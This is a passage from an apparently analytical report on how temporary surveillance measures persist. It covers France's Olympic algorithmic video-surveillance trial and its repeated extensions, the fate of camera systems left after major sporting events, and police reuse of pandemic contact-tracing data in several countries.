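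The operators are right that the trial was too short to judge several uses, most obviously crowd movements. Their argument supports a longer test under the same limits with better records, but not adding new kinds of places, which makes the test harder to interpret. It also applies more to some of the eight uses than to others. After the results on fires and falls, parliament could have dropped those two uses and kept testing the rest, but the debate was about whether to keep or reject the software as a whole.

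### The permission after March 2025

The permission expired on 31 March 2025. Parliament had voted to extend it in a law on transport security, but on 24 April the Conseil constitutionnel, which can review laws before they take effect, struck the extension down. An amendment at first reading must have at least an indirect link to the bill as introduced, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) explains in a submission to the court on a later law. The court found that the extension had no such link, even though two of the trial's four users were transport operators. The ruling was procedural and did not address whether the software worked or was acceptable.

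So for almost a year, nobody could lawfully use the software at events. The government tried again in its bill on the 2030 Winter Games in the French Alps, to which an extension was clearly more relevant. In the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, a rapporteur (the member who examines a bill for the committee) said everyone had seen in 2024 that the preparation was too short, and that waiting again would produce the same result. But the rapporteur also noted that the extension would end before the 2030 Games began, and approved of this on the grounds that an experiment should not drag on.

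The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, France's human rights league, opposed the security part of the bill and warned of serious violations of fundamental freedoms in *Projet de loi « Jeux olympiques et paralympiques 2030 »* (2025). The bill became law on 20 March 2026.

The rapporteur gave the new end date as 2028, while La Quadrature du Net gives 2027. Later changes to the law clearly point to 2027. The next amending bill changed 2027 to 2030 in another paragraph of the same article, and opponents of a longer extension asked to keep the date at 2027. Both dates fall before the 2030 Games, so the law on those Games provided a reason to revive the software but did not allow its use there.

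On 20 May 2026, two months after the Games law, the Sénat was already debating an article to extend the trial beyond 2027 and widen it. The article was part of a security bill known as RIPOST, after the French for "immediate responses" to public disorder. In June, the law committee of the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, adopted the amendment by Vicot and colleagues, which deleted the article. In July, the government proposed restoring it with an end date of 31 December 2030, and the full Assemblée agreed. A joint committee of the two houses kept that date, and the Sénat adopted the resulting text on 21 July.

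The joint committee's wording, printed with the Assemblée nationale's *2e séance du 21 juillet 2026* (2026), changes the software's purpose as well as the date. In 2023 the purpose was to secure certain events. Now it is to prevent terrorism and serious harm to people, at events and in other places. Supporters who said that the purposes had stayed strictly the same were right that the law names the same dangers, but they left out that securing an event used to be part of the purpose.

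The new text also covers "events" in general, no longer only sporting, recreational and cultural ones. It adds buildings and places open to the public that are particularly exposed to these dangers, permanently or because of exceptional circumstances, along with their surroundings. The interior minister decides which of these sites are listed.

The software can still run for up to one month for an event. For a place at risk because of exceptional circumstances, it can run for as long as those circumstances are expected to last, up to three months. Both periods are renewable. La Quadrature du Net focuses on the three-month limit and argues that repeated renewal could make the surveillance almost permanent.

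The rule for permanently exposed places is looser still, because the authorisation lasts as long as the permit for the cameras, normally five years in France. A five-year permit granted in autumn 2026 would outlast the experiment, so the prefect might not have to renew the software's authorisation before the end of 2030. The duty to suspend it when the conditions no longer hold remains, but that depends on someone noticing the change, whereas a monthly renewal prompts a regular check.

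The new text again allows the software to analyse images from drones, although the trial produced no results for them. A moving camera high above a crowd has a very different view from a fixed one in a station, so the station results are weak evidence of how well the software would work on drone images.

On 14 August 2026 the Conseil constitutionnel struck down several provisions of the RIPOST law, as RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026) reports, but the extension survived as Article 50. By early September the minister's list of buildings was still unknown, and La Quadrature du Net was asking whether the evaluation committee would be reappointed. Without another evaluation, the software would continue to be used until 2030 with no better evidence about it.

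La Quadrature du Net also doubts that the condition of particular risk is very restrictive. Under the 2023 law, prefects had found the necessary risk at Taylor Swift concerts, the NRJ Music Awards and Paris Saint-Germain football matches. Each decision is defensible, since terrorists have attacked large concerts. But if a pop concert qualifies because it draws a crowd, many railway stations and shopping centres would qualify too.

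In *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique*, Jusquiame (2026) reports that Toulouse experimented with a controversial video analysis program. Jusquiame quotes a speaker who says the technology was ready to find a person live on a street camera from a photograph, if the law allowed it in a terrorism case. Where the technology is already available, the Paris trial's legal ban on face recognition will last only as long as lawmakers want to keep it.

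### The attempt to add shops

While parliament was extending the trial, some of its members were trying to bring the same kind of software into shops. A bill by the deputy Paul Midy would originally have made this permanent. According to the report by the law committee of the Assemblée nationale, a new article in the internal security code would have let shops and shopping centres particularly exposed to assault and theft analyse their camera images automatically. The report presents this as a continuation of what France had done for the 2024 and 2030 Games.

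The Games are a weak precedent for using the software in shops. None of the eight uses in Paris involved detecting theft. Software that looks for shoplifters has to interpret small movements, such as a hand going into a bag, while the Paris software did best at counting and locating people. The Paris trial was also open only to public services and the security staff of the two transport operators, whereas alerts in a shop would presumably go to its employees or private guards. The committee could borrow mainly the idea of a legal framework from the Games.

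In January 2026 the committee turned the permanent rule into an experiment by adopting *Amendement n° CL28* (Midy, 2026), which set an end date of 31 December 2031. The committee's version covered any place open to the public with a particular risk of assault or theft, a much broader category than shops. The full Assemblée nationale then brought the end date forward to 31 December 2027 and required shops to tell the public about the software in advance.

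The bill made little progress after that, so its supporters tried to attach the measure to RIPOST. In July the Assemblée nationale adopted an amendment covering shops, supermarkets and shopping centres particularly exposed to theft, again until the end of 2027. The joint committee removed it. Both the shop proposal and the Paris trial involved software analysing footage from existing cameras, but the shop proposal failed in the same month that the Paris trial gained its widest extension.

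The earlier bill to allow automated surveillance in shops may have failed because Parliament had accepted the technology in 2023 as a response to the exceptional danger of terrorism, whereas shoplifting is an everyday problem. If a later bill succeeds, lawmakers should at least demand evidence of how the technology performs in shops before they cite its use at the Games.

### What a sunset clause can do

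A sunset clause makes supporters of a measure win a new vote to keep it, whereas an ordinary law stays in force until someone repeals it. This helps when lawmakers have to decide before they know much, because they can allow something for, say, two years, look at the results and decide again.

An end date can be a real safeguard, a way to win votes for a measure, or, often, both. Members who would refuse a permanent power may accept a temporary one, and its supporters know this. Midy's bill looks like an example. Its sponsor turned a permanent rule into an experiment, and the full chamber then cut the experiment from almost six years to less than two.

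Under the first end date, use of the Paris software had to stop in the spring of 2025, and it stayed unlawful for nearly a year. But it stopped because parliament had put the extension in the wrong bill, after a majority had already voted to continue. Lawmakers replaced the second end date, in 2027, with one in 2030 within months of setting it. One law can't show how often sunset clauses end a measure, but this one shows how little they may hinder its supporters, since changing the date takes a single line in a bill about something else.

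Part of the problem was that the evaluation appeared in January 2025, less than three months before the permission expired. A parliament can't debate a report, hear from critics and draft a proper bill in ten weeks. The RIPOST text allows more time for some of its other experiments, requiring that parliament receive an evaluation at least six months before they end. One would let private security guards wear cameras for three years. Another would let road crews' vehicles carry cameras for five years, with software that warns of dangerous traffic.

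A report delivered on time doesn't help if nobody acts on it. When parliament voted on the software in 2026, it relied mainly on the results from 2024, because using the software had been unlawful for most of the time in between. Two extensions in five months rested on much the same evidence, which had been inconclusive from the start.

A stronger clause would set out in advance what result justifies renewal. For instance, lawmakers could have required operators to measure missed events for each use, and let any use with too few relevant alerts lapse unless parliament voted for it separately. Detection of fires and falls would then probably have ended in 2025, while intrusion detection continued. Dumont and de La Gontrie describe the 2023 law's safeguards in some detail and mention no such test. The drawback is that lawmakers would have to choose a figure before knowing what is achievable,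 and might choose badly. However, they could correct a bad figure later, and would have to explain why.

The Conseil d'État, which also advises the government on bills, describes the wider pattern in *Avis sur un projet de loi renforçant la sécurité du quotidien* (2026), its opinion on the draft RIPOST bill. It observes that governments justify restrictions on liberty by citing exceptional circumstances, terrorism or very serious crime, and later make them permanent or extend them in steps to other offences and threats. The opinion is dated 19 March 2026, the day before the law on the 2030 Games revived the camera trial.

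The remark was about security measures in general, not this software, and its main example was body cameras. The draft contained two new sets of rules for them, in addition to the existing rules for police officers, gendarmes, municipal police, prison guards, rural wardens and transport police. Each extension could look modest compared with the ones before it.

The Conseil d'État argues that judging whether a restriction is constitutional requires looking at its combined effect with other measures that serve the same aim, as well as its own effect. This addresses a weakness of sunset clauses, which bring measures back one at a time, which encourages lawmakers to ask only whether the next step is small. For the cameras, this would mean considering the software together with the longer storage of number-plate records and the wider access to city cameras that the same law allows. The Conseil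 d'État asked the government for a general review of such measures and offered to carry out the necessary studies.

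## Equipment left in place after Olympics and World Cups

The Paris software had to stop when its permission lapsed in March 2025, but the cameras kept filming because most of them were there before the trial. Other hosts of big sporting events have bought or leased whole camera networks for a few weeks' use. Whether that equipment comes down afterwards often depends more on who owns it and whether keeping it requires a decision than on how well it worked.

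### Why equipment stays

Giulianotti and Klauser (2010), in *Security Governance and Sport Mega-events*, use the term "security legacy" for security measures and their effects that still matter after the event. They count new laws, policing methods and redevelopment as legacies, but call technology, especially cameras, the most obvious legacy of recent events. Beijing spent most of its security budget for the 2008 Olympics on technology and kept the cameras in place afterwards.

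Cost is part of the reason the equipment stays. Sydney spent about $180 million on Olympic security in 2000, and Athens spent about $1.5 billion in 2004, at the first Summer Games after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Removing cameras doesn't recover that money, so officials only have to decide whether the cameras are worth the cost of running them, which can be very low. Krause reports in *Fla. Police Eliminate Controversial Facial-Recognition System* that in Ybor City, a nightlife district of Tampa, Florida, one officer watched 36 cameras at peak hours on three nights a week.

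The event also leaves behind a control room and staff who have learned to use it and may want to keep it. IFSEC Global, a security trade publication, carried a forecast that the legacy would include improved control rooms and more and better cameras.

Disappointing results from surveillance cameras don't necessarily lead to their removal, and can become an argument for adding to the system. Cameras produce more footage than anyone can watch, and *The Tampa “Smart CCTV” Experiment* (Gates, 2010) describes how police forces respond by looking for software to monitor it.

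People also get used to the cameras. In the University of Victoria's *Mega-events like the Olympics leave behind much more than fond memories*, the political scientist Colin Bennett calls the higher level of security after an event the "new normal". He adds that databases of personal information outlast events, and that organisers share them with other venues out of public view.

Leaving a camera up requires no vote, but whoever orders its removal may have to explain the decision if a crime later happens there. Officials can also find a new reason for the camera after the event. Philip Boyle and Kevin Haggerty wrote in 2009 that hosts may have equipment "re-rationalised for other uses" once the Games are over. *Algorithmic Olympics* (Zatsepina and Lee Ludvigsen, 2025) quotes the phrase in its review of this research. Whether equipment stays in use also depends on its type. Samatas lists a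 surveillance balloon as the characteristic technology of Rio 2016, and keeping a balloon in the air takes continued work.

### Athens and the traffic cameras

After the 2004 Games, the Greek police could use the Olympic street cameras in Athens only to manage traffic, under a permit from the country's data protection authority. After the London bombings of July 2005, the police asked to use the footage to fight crime as well. The authority refused and renewed the traffic-only permit until May 2006, as SecurityInfoWatch's *Greek Authorities* (2005) reports.

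That report counts 293 cameras, while *From thought control to traffic control* (Samatas, 2008) counts more than 1,200 Olympic cameras in Greece. The smaller figure presumably covers only the street network in Athens.

The restriction to traffic did not last. The police wanted to use the cameras to watch demonstrations, and the authority's head resigned in November 2007 after losing the dispute, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2008). The Georgia Straight's *Civil liberties watchdog criticizes Vancouver’s Olympic security camera plan* reports that his deputy and two other members also left in protest at the use of traffic cameras to monitor demonstrations. Because the cameras were still up, the police needed to win the dispute only once, even though the regulator had a clear rule and the formal power to enforce it.

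How well the equipment worked seems to have had little to do with any of this. The central command system, meant to link the cameras with other sources, did not work during the Games or for a long time afterwards, according to a description of a book on the affair in Statewatch's *GREECE*. The cameras could still film without it.

Many Greeks opposed using the cameras even for monitoring traffic. Samatas attributes this opposition mainly to memories of a police state that had watched people because of their political opinions. Arsonists damaged or destroyed more than 50 street cameras in Athens in the year after the Games.

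### Face recognition in Tampa

In January 2001, police in Tampa scanned the crowd at the Super Bowl with face recognition software on loan from its makers. They got 19 matches in a crowd of 100,000, none with serious criminals, according to the Los Angeles Times (2001). Five months later, face recognition was running on the streets of Ybor City, a Tampa district.

The face-recognition software used on the streets of Ybor City, FaceIt, came from Visionics, a competitor of the stadium's supplier. The city had decided in 1997 to pay for the cameras there. Security Sales & Integration's *Viisage Face-Recognition Technology Used at Sporting Events* (2001) reports that the stadium's supplier had run its system in both places for only eight days. The police did not keep that equipment, but they still wanted to use face recognition, and Visionics offered them FaceIt for free. Gates found signs that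 several members of the city council had not fully understood what they were approving.

The American Civil Liberties Union obtained the operators' logs under Florida's open-records law. *Drawing a Blank* (Stanley and Steinhardt, 2002) reports that the logs for four days in July 2001 contained 14 alerts, all false. In two cases the software had matched a person with someone of the opposite sex. By mid-August the police had suspended use of the software, which they blamed on a reorganisation of police districts.

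Yet in a controlled test, the police had put people's faces into the database and sent those people to Ybor City, where FaceIt identified about 80% of them. When Krause asked why it had found nobody in real use, the police spokesman said that was a good question and suggested asking the manufacturer.

Part of the explanation is probably that the software checked so few faces. In the first summer, it could check a face only after an operator had zoomed in on it. One night in July, the operator captured 457 faces. A detective put weekend crowds at up to 30,000 and a local newspaper put a typical Friday at 125,000, so the operator was checking about 0.4% to 1.5% of visitors. Even if FaceIt recognised 80% of the wanted people whose faces it captured, it would have found at best about 1 in 80 of the wanted people in the crowd. In the controlled test, the operators may well have known whom to look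 for.

This can't be the whole explanation, because an upgrade in 2002 let six cameras scan the crowd at once and the system still found no matches after another year. Poor light and awkward angles were known problems for face recognition at the time. Perhaps few people wanted by the police went to Ybor City.

In August 2003 the police chose not to renew their annual agreement with the supplier of the face software, according to Nextgov's *Tampa drops face software* (2003). Their spokesman said the reason was the lack of arrests from the software, not privacy. The 36 cameras stayed, and the police credited them with arrests for drug dealing and fights. Gates notes that shutting down the cameras was never a serious option.

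The police later returned to face recognition. IAPP (2010), the association of privacy professionals, reports that by 2010 they were photographing people stopped for traffic violations and comparing the pictures with 7.5 million mug shots, which had led to more than 500 arrests. Recognizing someone from a close photograph taken while they stand still is much easier than recognizing a face in a moving crowd.

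Virginia Beach, a resort town, had also installed FaceIt. After a year it had led to no arrests, and police had gone out to check a match only twice. One person disappeared into the crowd and the other was the wrong person. Senior officers still said the system would stay, according to the Los Angeles Times' *One Last City Is Scanning for Faces in the Crowd*. Virginia Beach had spent about $200,000 on its system, most of it from a grant, while Tampa had paid nothing for the software. This contrast is consistent with officials finding it harder to abandon something they have paid for, but two cities are too few to prove it, and Virginia Beach had also held public forums and set up an independent audit group, which could also explain the difference.

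### Vancouver takes its cameras down

Vancouver had two camera systems for the 2010 Winter Games. A security unit led by the federal police leased about 900 cameras to watch the venue perimeters, and the city bought 89 for downtown streets. Many people expected both systems to stay. During the Games, Galasso (2010) wrote in *Smile, Vancouver!* that nearly 1,000 new cameras were "here to stay", and campaigners cited Athens as a precedent.

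The City of Vancouver's cameras for the 2010 Winter Olympics went live on 2 February, and crews had taken them down by 2 April. *Privacy and the Vancouver Olympics* (Saunders, 2010) reports that the contractor was also removing the venue cameras by June.

The police had not asked for the cameras to be removed. *Vancouver police want say in future of Olympic surveillance cameras*, in The Georgia Straight, reports that they had found the city's cameras "very useful". They gave the example of a 16-year-old boy hit by a car in a crowd after a hockey game. Staff saw it happen on screen, and an ambulance set out almost at once. The police wanted an extensive review of the system and a say in the cameras' future. A councillor replied that removal was already under way and that this plan had been clear from the outset.

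The council had approved the street cameras in 2009 as a temporary system for the Games. Federal and provincial privacy commissioners had followed the planning and sought assurances that the cameras would come down. During 18 months of preparation, the city gave the provincial commissioner regular updates and an assessment of the effects on privacy. The city kept footage for no more than 21 days unless it was needed for an investigation. The service contract for the venue cameras included their removal, and the unit in charge of them was due to disband after the Games.

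| Equipment | Ownership | What could end its use | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens street cameras | Olympic purchase | Permit for traffic only, due for renewal | Stayed, and police used them on demonstrations |
| Tampa cameras | City purchase | No set end | Stayed |
| Tampa face software | Free loan | Annual agreement | Ended after two years |
| Vancouver venue cameras | Lease | Contract that included removal | Came down |
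| Vancouver street cameras | City purchase | Approval for the Games only | Came down, with 14 kept for large events |

Leasing evidently helps get equipment removed, but the city of Vancouver also took down cameras it owned. It had bought them because that was cheaper than leasing, and planned to sell 75 and keep 14 for "large events", a term it had yet to define. As with other equipment kept after such events, the next debate will be about when to use those 14 rather than whether to buy them.

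An expiry date isn't enough by itself either. The Athens permit had one, but the authority renewed it for a use that seemed harmless, and the cameras stayed in place. In Vancouver, the plan was to remove the equipment, not just review it, and someone was assigned to do it.

Once Vancouver's Olympic cameras were gone, their supporters had to win a new decision to get them back. Footage from the cameras would have helped after a hockey riot in 2011, when the police had to ask the public for phone pictures to identify rioters. A 2013 opinion piece in the Gastown Gazette used this to argue for an expanded camera system. The council also defeated a motion for street cameras, according to OpenMedia's *A small fight with a BIG win*. Los Angeles, which hosts the Summer Games in 2028, could copy the arrangement by writing removal into its contracts.

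### London and the trouble with predictions

London already had so many cameras that it is much harder to tell what the 2012 Games left behind. Fussey and Coaffee wrote in *Olympic Rings of Steel*, before the Games, that other hosts had used the Olympics to justify installing permanent surveillance, while London was adding to systems it had built up over decades of terrorism. Newham, the borough where the main stadium stood, had put face recognition on its street cameras in 1998, three years before Tampa. Its security chief said the purpose was to reduce fear of crime and make criminals think they were more likely to get caught.

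A researcher could learn little about the effect of the Games from a count of Newham's cameras in 2013 without also knowing what the borough had before, what it bought for the event and what it would have bought anyway.

Much of the writing on security legacies was published before the event it discusses, so it can only predict what will remain. Giulianotti and Klauser expected London 2012 to bring microphones on street cameras and a massive extension of the national DNA database. Such forecasts are useful as warnings but aren't records of what happened, and the Vancouver forecast shows how wrong they can be. Zatsepina and Lee Ludvigsen are more careful, arguing that the problems they identify in Paris may outlast the Games and may recur at later Olympics and World Cups if hosts adopt similar technology. The French extensions have since confirmed that the problems outlasted the Games.

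### Moscow and the arrest of Nikolay Glukhin

In September 2017, before hosting football World Cup matches in the summer of 2018, Moscow equipped more than 3,000 cameras with live face recognition, which checks the faces of passers-by as they appear on camera. In the spring of 2018, it installed face recognition cameras in the metro. The mayor reported a test of the live system in 2019, two years after the first cameras received it. By September 2020, all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had live face recognition, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023).

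The dates suggest that the World Cup hastened the work in the metro, but the tournament can't explain the whole expansion. An April 2017 government decree on transport security already required the metro's highest-security stations to have video systems that could identify "target persons". The police had access to the data. Most of the city's cameras may have got face recognition only after the tournament, when it was no longer needed to protect visiting fans.

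On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. The figure held a banner about the case. The next day, police monitoring the internet for extremism found pictures of the ride on a public channel of the messaging app Telegram. Glukhin's name did not appear in the pictures, but within two days the police identified him and found his address. On 30 August they arrested him in a metro station. He later testified that officers told him the face recognition cameras had found him.

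He was charged with failing to notify the authorities of a solo demonstration. Russian law requires no notice for one person with a placard, but does require it if the person uses a "quickly (de)assembled object". The Moscow court decided that a cardboard figure with a prop was such an object and fined him 20,000 roubles, about €283.

The arrest came months before Moscow began using its cameras against people breaking quarantine in 2020, so quarantine enforcement did not lead the police to use face recognition against protesters.

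In July 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to freedom of expression and private life. On expression, the judges noted that the protest was peaceful and had disrupted nothing, and that the Russian courts had considered only the need to punish a breach of the rules. On private life, they called face recognition particularly intrusive and held that using it live requires the highest level of justification. Using it to find a peaceful protester who had committed a minor offence met no "pressing social need". The court awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

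The Russian law on covert investigative measures formally applied only to crimes, and the country's constitutional court had held in 1998 that police must stop using them once an offence turned out not to be criminal. Glukhin raised this on appeal in Moscow and lost. Other laws were much broader. One allowed the authorities to process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", which in practice seemed to cover any court case. Russian law did not restrict when or why police could use face recognition, or whom they could look for.

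The judges said they were deciding only whether the use of face recognition on Glukhin was justified, and Cocito (2024), in *Glukhin v. Russia*, stresses that they left room for police to use it under detailed rules and strong safeguards. The ruling probably changed little in Moscow, because Russia's government had stopped answering the court in March 2022 and the country had left the European Convention on Human Rights that September. For countries still in the convention, the ruling means that a camera network's original security purpose doesn't justify whatever the police do with it later.

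The judges also had to infer that the police had used face recognition, because Russian law did not require officers to record its use or tell the person concerned, and the government neither confirmed nor denied it. They relied on how quickly the police had identified Glukhin, the absence of any other explanation, and the government's reference to the transport decree. In Tampa, by contrast, operators kept logs for a few weeks and a state law let outsiders read them, so the public learned within months that the system had found nobody.

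## Pandemic data and software put to other uses

Many of the systems that governments introduced for the COVID-19 pandemic were not AI. Contact-tracing apps mostly recorded who had been near whom, and China's health codes were coloured squares on a phone. These systems are still good evidence about temporary AI systems, because governments asked whole populations to accept them for one emergency purpose, and police and other officials soon found further uses for them. Some limits on those uses lasted for years, while others failed within months.

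### What Singapore promised about TraceTogether

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020. The app used Bluetooth to detect other users' phones nearby and kept an encrypted record of these contacts on the phone for 25 days. If a user tested positive, the record went to the health ministry, whose staff used it to find people who might need to quarantine. The app did not record location, but it registered each user's phone number and, from about June, national identity number.

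The minister in charge told parliament that TraceTogether data was "only used for contact tracing" (Balakrishnan, 2020, *TraceTogether Programme*). About 1.5 million people had downloaded the app by then. It worked badly on iPhones, which suspended its Bluetooth scanning when it ran in the background, so the government also developed a small wearable token. According to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Factsheet* (2020), the token had no GPS or internet connection, and health staff could read it only if the user handed it over.

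Take-up of Singapore's contact-tracing system was slow at first because people worried about privacy. It rose to almost 80% of residents after the government gave assurances and made the system compulsory for entering some public places, such as malls, according to The Vibes' *Singapore admits police can access contact tracing data*.

On 4 January 2021, a member of parliament asked whether the police could use TraceTogether data in criminal investigations. Tan (2021) replied for the government, in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, that they could, because the Criminal Procedure Code let them obtain any data. Fortune (2021) reports that the police had already used the data in a murder investigation. The day after Tan's reply, Balakrishnan (2021) admitted in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* that he had not thought of the code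 when he gave his earlier assurance.

The promise had therefore been wrong from the start. No official had decided to widen the use of the data, because the police power was older than the app and nobody had made an exception to it. A member of the public raised the problem with the minister in October 2020, according to Techgoondu's *Restrictions on use of TraceTogether data are good* (2021), but the government took another three months to correct itself. The opposition Workers' Party (2021) complained that several ministers had given blanket assurances since at least mid-2020. The ministry also edited its June factsheet on 6 January, so readers need an older copy to see the original wording.

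Balakrishnan defended the power itself, arguing that police can already get phone and bank records and that it would be unreasonable to put one kind of data out of their reach when someone has been murdered. The argument is fair, and many users might have accepted it before installing the app, but he made it only afterward. Participation had passed 80% by February, so the disclosure didn't obviously drive people away. But participation is a poor measure of trust, because shoppers needed the system to get into a mall.

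### The law that followed

On 8 January the government acknowledged its error and promised a law, which it brought to parliament as an urgent bill on 1 February. The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) allowed public agencies to use personally identifiable data only for contact tracing. The police kept access for seven categories of serious offence, including terrorism, causing death, kidnapping, rape and drug offences that carry the death penalty.

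The bill overrode all other laws and applied to data already collected. People could refuse an order that went beyond the bill's limits, and an official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both. A minister could bring further tracing systems under the same rules by order, but only parliament could add offences to the list. This prevented the easiest form of function creep, in which a minister adds one offence at a time.

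The law allowed police far less access than the old code had, but more than ministers had promised, so whether it was a gain for privacy depends on the comparison. It also did not restrict de-identified data. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) lists epidemiological research and checking how well businesses' safety measures worked among the permitted uses of such data.

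The system had no set end date. A minister had to decide when it was no longer needed, and the agency in charge then had to stop collecting data and delete what it held. The minister chose 5 January 2024. By 1 February the government had deleted the data, dismantled the servers and removed the app from the app stores, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024). The exception is data from one murder case of May 2020, which the police are keeping indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence.

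That exception is hard to object to, since a convicted person may need the evidence, but it means that a single police use made some of the data permanent. The rest, which was deleted, came from two systems that about 10 million visitors also had to use. Techgoondu's *Contact tracing data deleted in Singapore but audit will add transparency* (2024) argued for an audit of the deletion.

### Luca and the police in Mainz

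From November 2020, German law allowed contact data to be used only for contact tracing. The Luca app, which replaced the paper lists on which restaurants had to record their guests, also encrypted the data. A guest scanned a code on arrival, and the venue received a record it could not read. If someone at the venue tested positive, the venue could release the records to the local health office, which could decrypt them, according to the Science Media Center's *Luca-App*. The operator deleted records after 30 days.

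In November 2021 a 39-year-old man was found with severe head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz and died. Police and prosecutors asked the health office for the guests' details to find witnesses. The office got data on 21 people through the operator of the Luca contact-tracing app and passed it on to investigators, and police then questioned those people, according to *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022), a statement by the state's data protection commissioner (LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz). The authorities had apparently faked an infection at the restaurant to get the records released, according to 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022).

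The encryption worked as intended, keeping the venue and outsiders from reading the records while giving the health office access. The health office then did what the police asked. The app's developers said they often received such requests from law enforcement and routinely refused them, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022).

The commissioner said the law was clear and the use of the data was unlawful, and the authorities involved conceded this. Two months later the chief public prosecutor's office in Koblenz, which supervises the Mainz prosecutors, reviewed the files and concluded that the access had been lawful. The Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz (2022) would give the reasons for that case only in a closed session. In three other cases, the Koblenz office had weighed people's privacy against the seriousness of the crimes, which included attempted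 manslaughter in a bar, although the commissioner evidently thought parliament had already done that weighing.

Those three cases all involved paper lists, as did a fourth, in which the police found a man who had made a sexual insult to a waitress. (Prosecutors dropped the fourth because they considered the data unusable.) The Mainz case was the only one in the state in which investigators got data from Luca. Encryption may have discouraged reuse even where it couldn't prevent it, since police could read a paper list at the venue without decrypting anything. The numbers are consistent with this, but they are tiny, and nobody compared how many venues used each method.

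By the time of the Koblenz review, the state had cancelled its Luca contract and restaurants no longer had to collect guests' details. The justice minister saw no need for further action, partly because there would be no new data to misuse.

### Red codes for bank customers in Henan

Officials in the Chinese province of Henan repurposed a pandemic health code system without extracting any data from it. Chinese cities and provinces issued the codes on people's phones. A green code let its holder into public places. A red code meant that the holder was infected or had been in close contact with an infected person, and so had to quarantine and could not use public transport.

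In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan stopped letting customers withdraw their savings. In June, customers who travelled to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money found that their health codes had turned red. Investigators counted 1,317 customers with red codes, 871 of whom were outside the province, according to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*. Two officials in the city's epidemic control centre had decided to turn the codes red, and three other people had carried out the decision.

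Provincial rules already prohibited this, but they hadn't stopped five people with access to the system from changing a setting. The authorities dismissed one of the two officials, demoted the other and gave the remaining three demerits. Publicity seems to have got the codes changed back. One customer told Sixth Tone (*Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*) that her family's codes turned green on the day the story received intensive coverage. The investigators did not explain how the officials had got the list of bank customers, which they needed to know whose codes to change.

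Henan bank customers got red health codes again in July 2022, three weeks after the punishments. Nine customers in different provinces told Sixth Tone about the codes (*Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code*, 2022), and one said hers turned green within minutes of a call to the Zhengzhou city hotline. About 400 customers had planned to go to the city that day. Zhengzhou's data bureau blamed a system upgrade. Counting how many people with no money in those banks also got red codes overnight would have tested that explanation.

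### Contact records that stayed on phones

Apple and Google designed their exposure notification system so that no central list of contacts existed for anyone to request. Each phone broadcast random identifiers by Bluetooth, changed them every 10 to 20 minutes, and stored those it received from nearby phones. When a user tested positive and chose to report it, other phones received the information needed to recognise that user's identifiers, and each phone looked for a match among the identifiers it had stored. According to Apple and Google's *Exposure Notification FAQ v1.1*, neither the companies nor other users learned who had tested positive. The system also did not record locations, so police in Mainz could not have used it to find out who had been in a restaurant.

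Apple and Google kept the power to switch off their exposure notification system region by region. In their *Exposure Notification FAQ v1.0* they wrote that they "can disable" it when it was no longer needed, and in the next version that they "will". More than 30 American states adopted the system, and in most of them it stopped working after the national emergency expired on 11 May 2023, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Exposure Notification System Guide*. Engadget's *Most states halt use of Google and Apple's COVID-19 exposure notification system* reports that the states themselves turned it off.

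In 2021 the privacy company AppCensus found that Android phones were also writing the identifiers to a system log that some preinstalled apps could read. Google changed the software, and no misuse came to light.

The Apple and Google design also had a drawback, since health officials couldn't see who had met whom. Singapore's contact tracers got a list of names to call, and Singapore credited TraceTogether and its other digital tools with cutting the average time for tracing contacts from four days to less than a day and a half. The contact-tracing app for England and Wales used the Apple and Google design and gave officials no such list, but a 2021 study in *Nature* estimated that it had prevented between 284,000 and 594,000 infections in the last three months of 2020.

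The arrangement left two American companies to decide what a government's app could do. Singapore had repeatedly asked Apple for a way around the Bluetooth problem, and Apple had refused. Even for people who are glad of that refusal, it matters that voters cannot remove a company and that a company can change its mind.

### Australia writes the limits into law

Australia's COVIDSafe app worked much like TraceTogether, keeping contact records on the phone and, for users who tested positive, in a central store. The main difference was that Australia legislated sooner. The app came out on 26 April 2020 under a temporary order from the health minister, and parliament passed a dedicated privacy law less than three weeks later, while Singapore took almost 11 months.

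Under the Australian law, anyone who used the app's data for an unauthorised purpose could go to prison for up to five years. The police could use the data only to investigate breaches of the privacy law itself, not other crimes, including murder and terrorism. It was also a crime to make someone install the app, for example as a condition of entering a shop. Once the health minister decided the app was no longer needed, officials had to delete the central data store as soon as reasonably practicable. The government shut the app down in August 2022.

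The inspector-general who oversees Australia's intelligence agencies found that some of them had picked up COVIDSafe data while collecting other material, but found no evidence that they had decrypted or used it. A criminal penalty for misuse doesn't prevent incidental collection, though it gives agencies a good reason not to use the data.

The law covered only this app, which left a larger gap. Western Australia had its own app, SafeWA, which people used to check in at shops and restaurants. The state government had told them that the data was for contact tracing, but police obtained it for investigations, including one into the murder of a former motorcycle gang leader. As in Singapore, police used an ordinary power that the government's promise had not removed. In June 2021, the state passed a law to stop them.

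COVIDSafe is a less impressive example of strict data rules being kept than it first appears, because the app held little data worth stealing, and such rules are easier to keep when nobody badly wants the data. According to the government, the app cost more than A$21 million and found two infected people whom human contact tracers had missed.

### How many people have to cooperate

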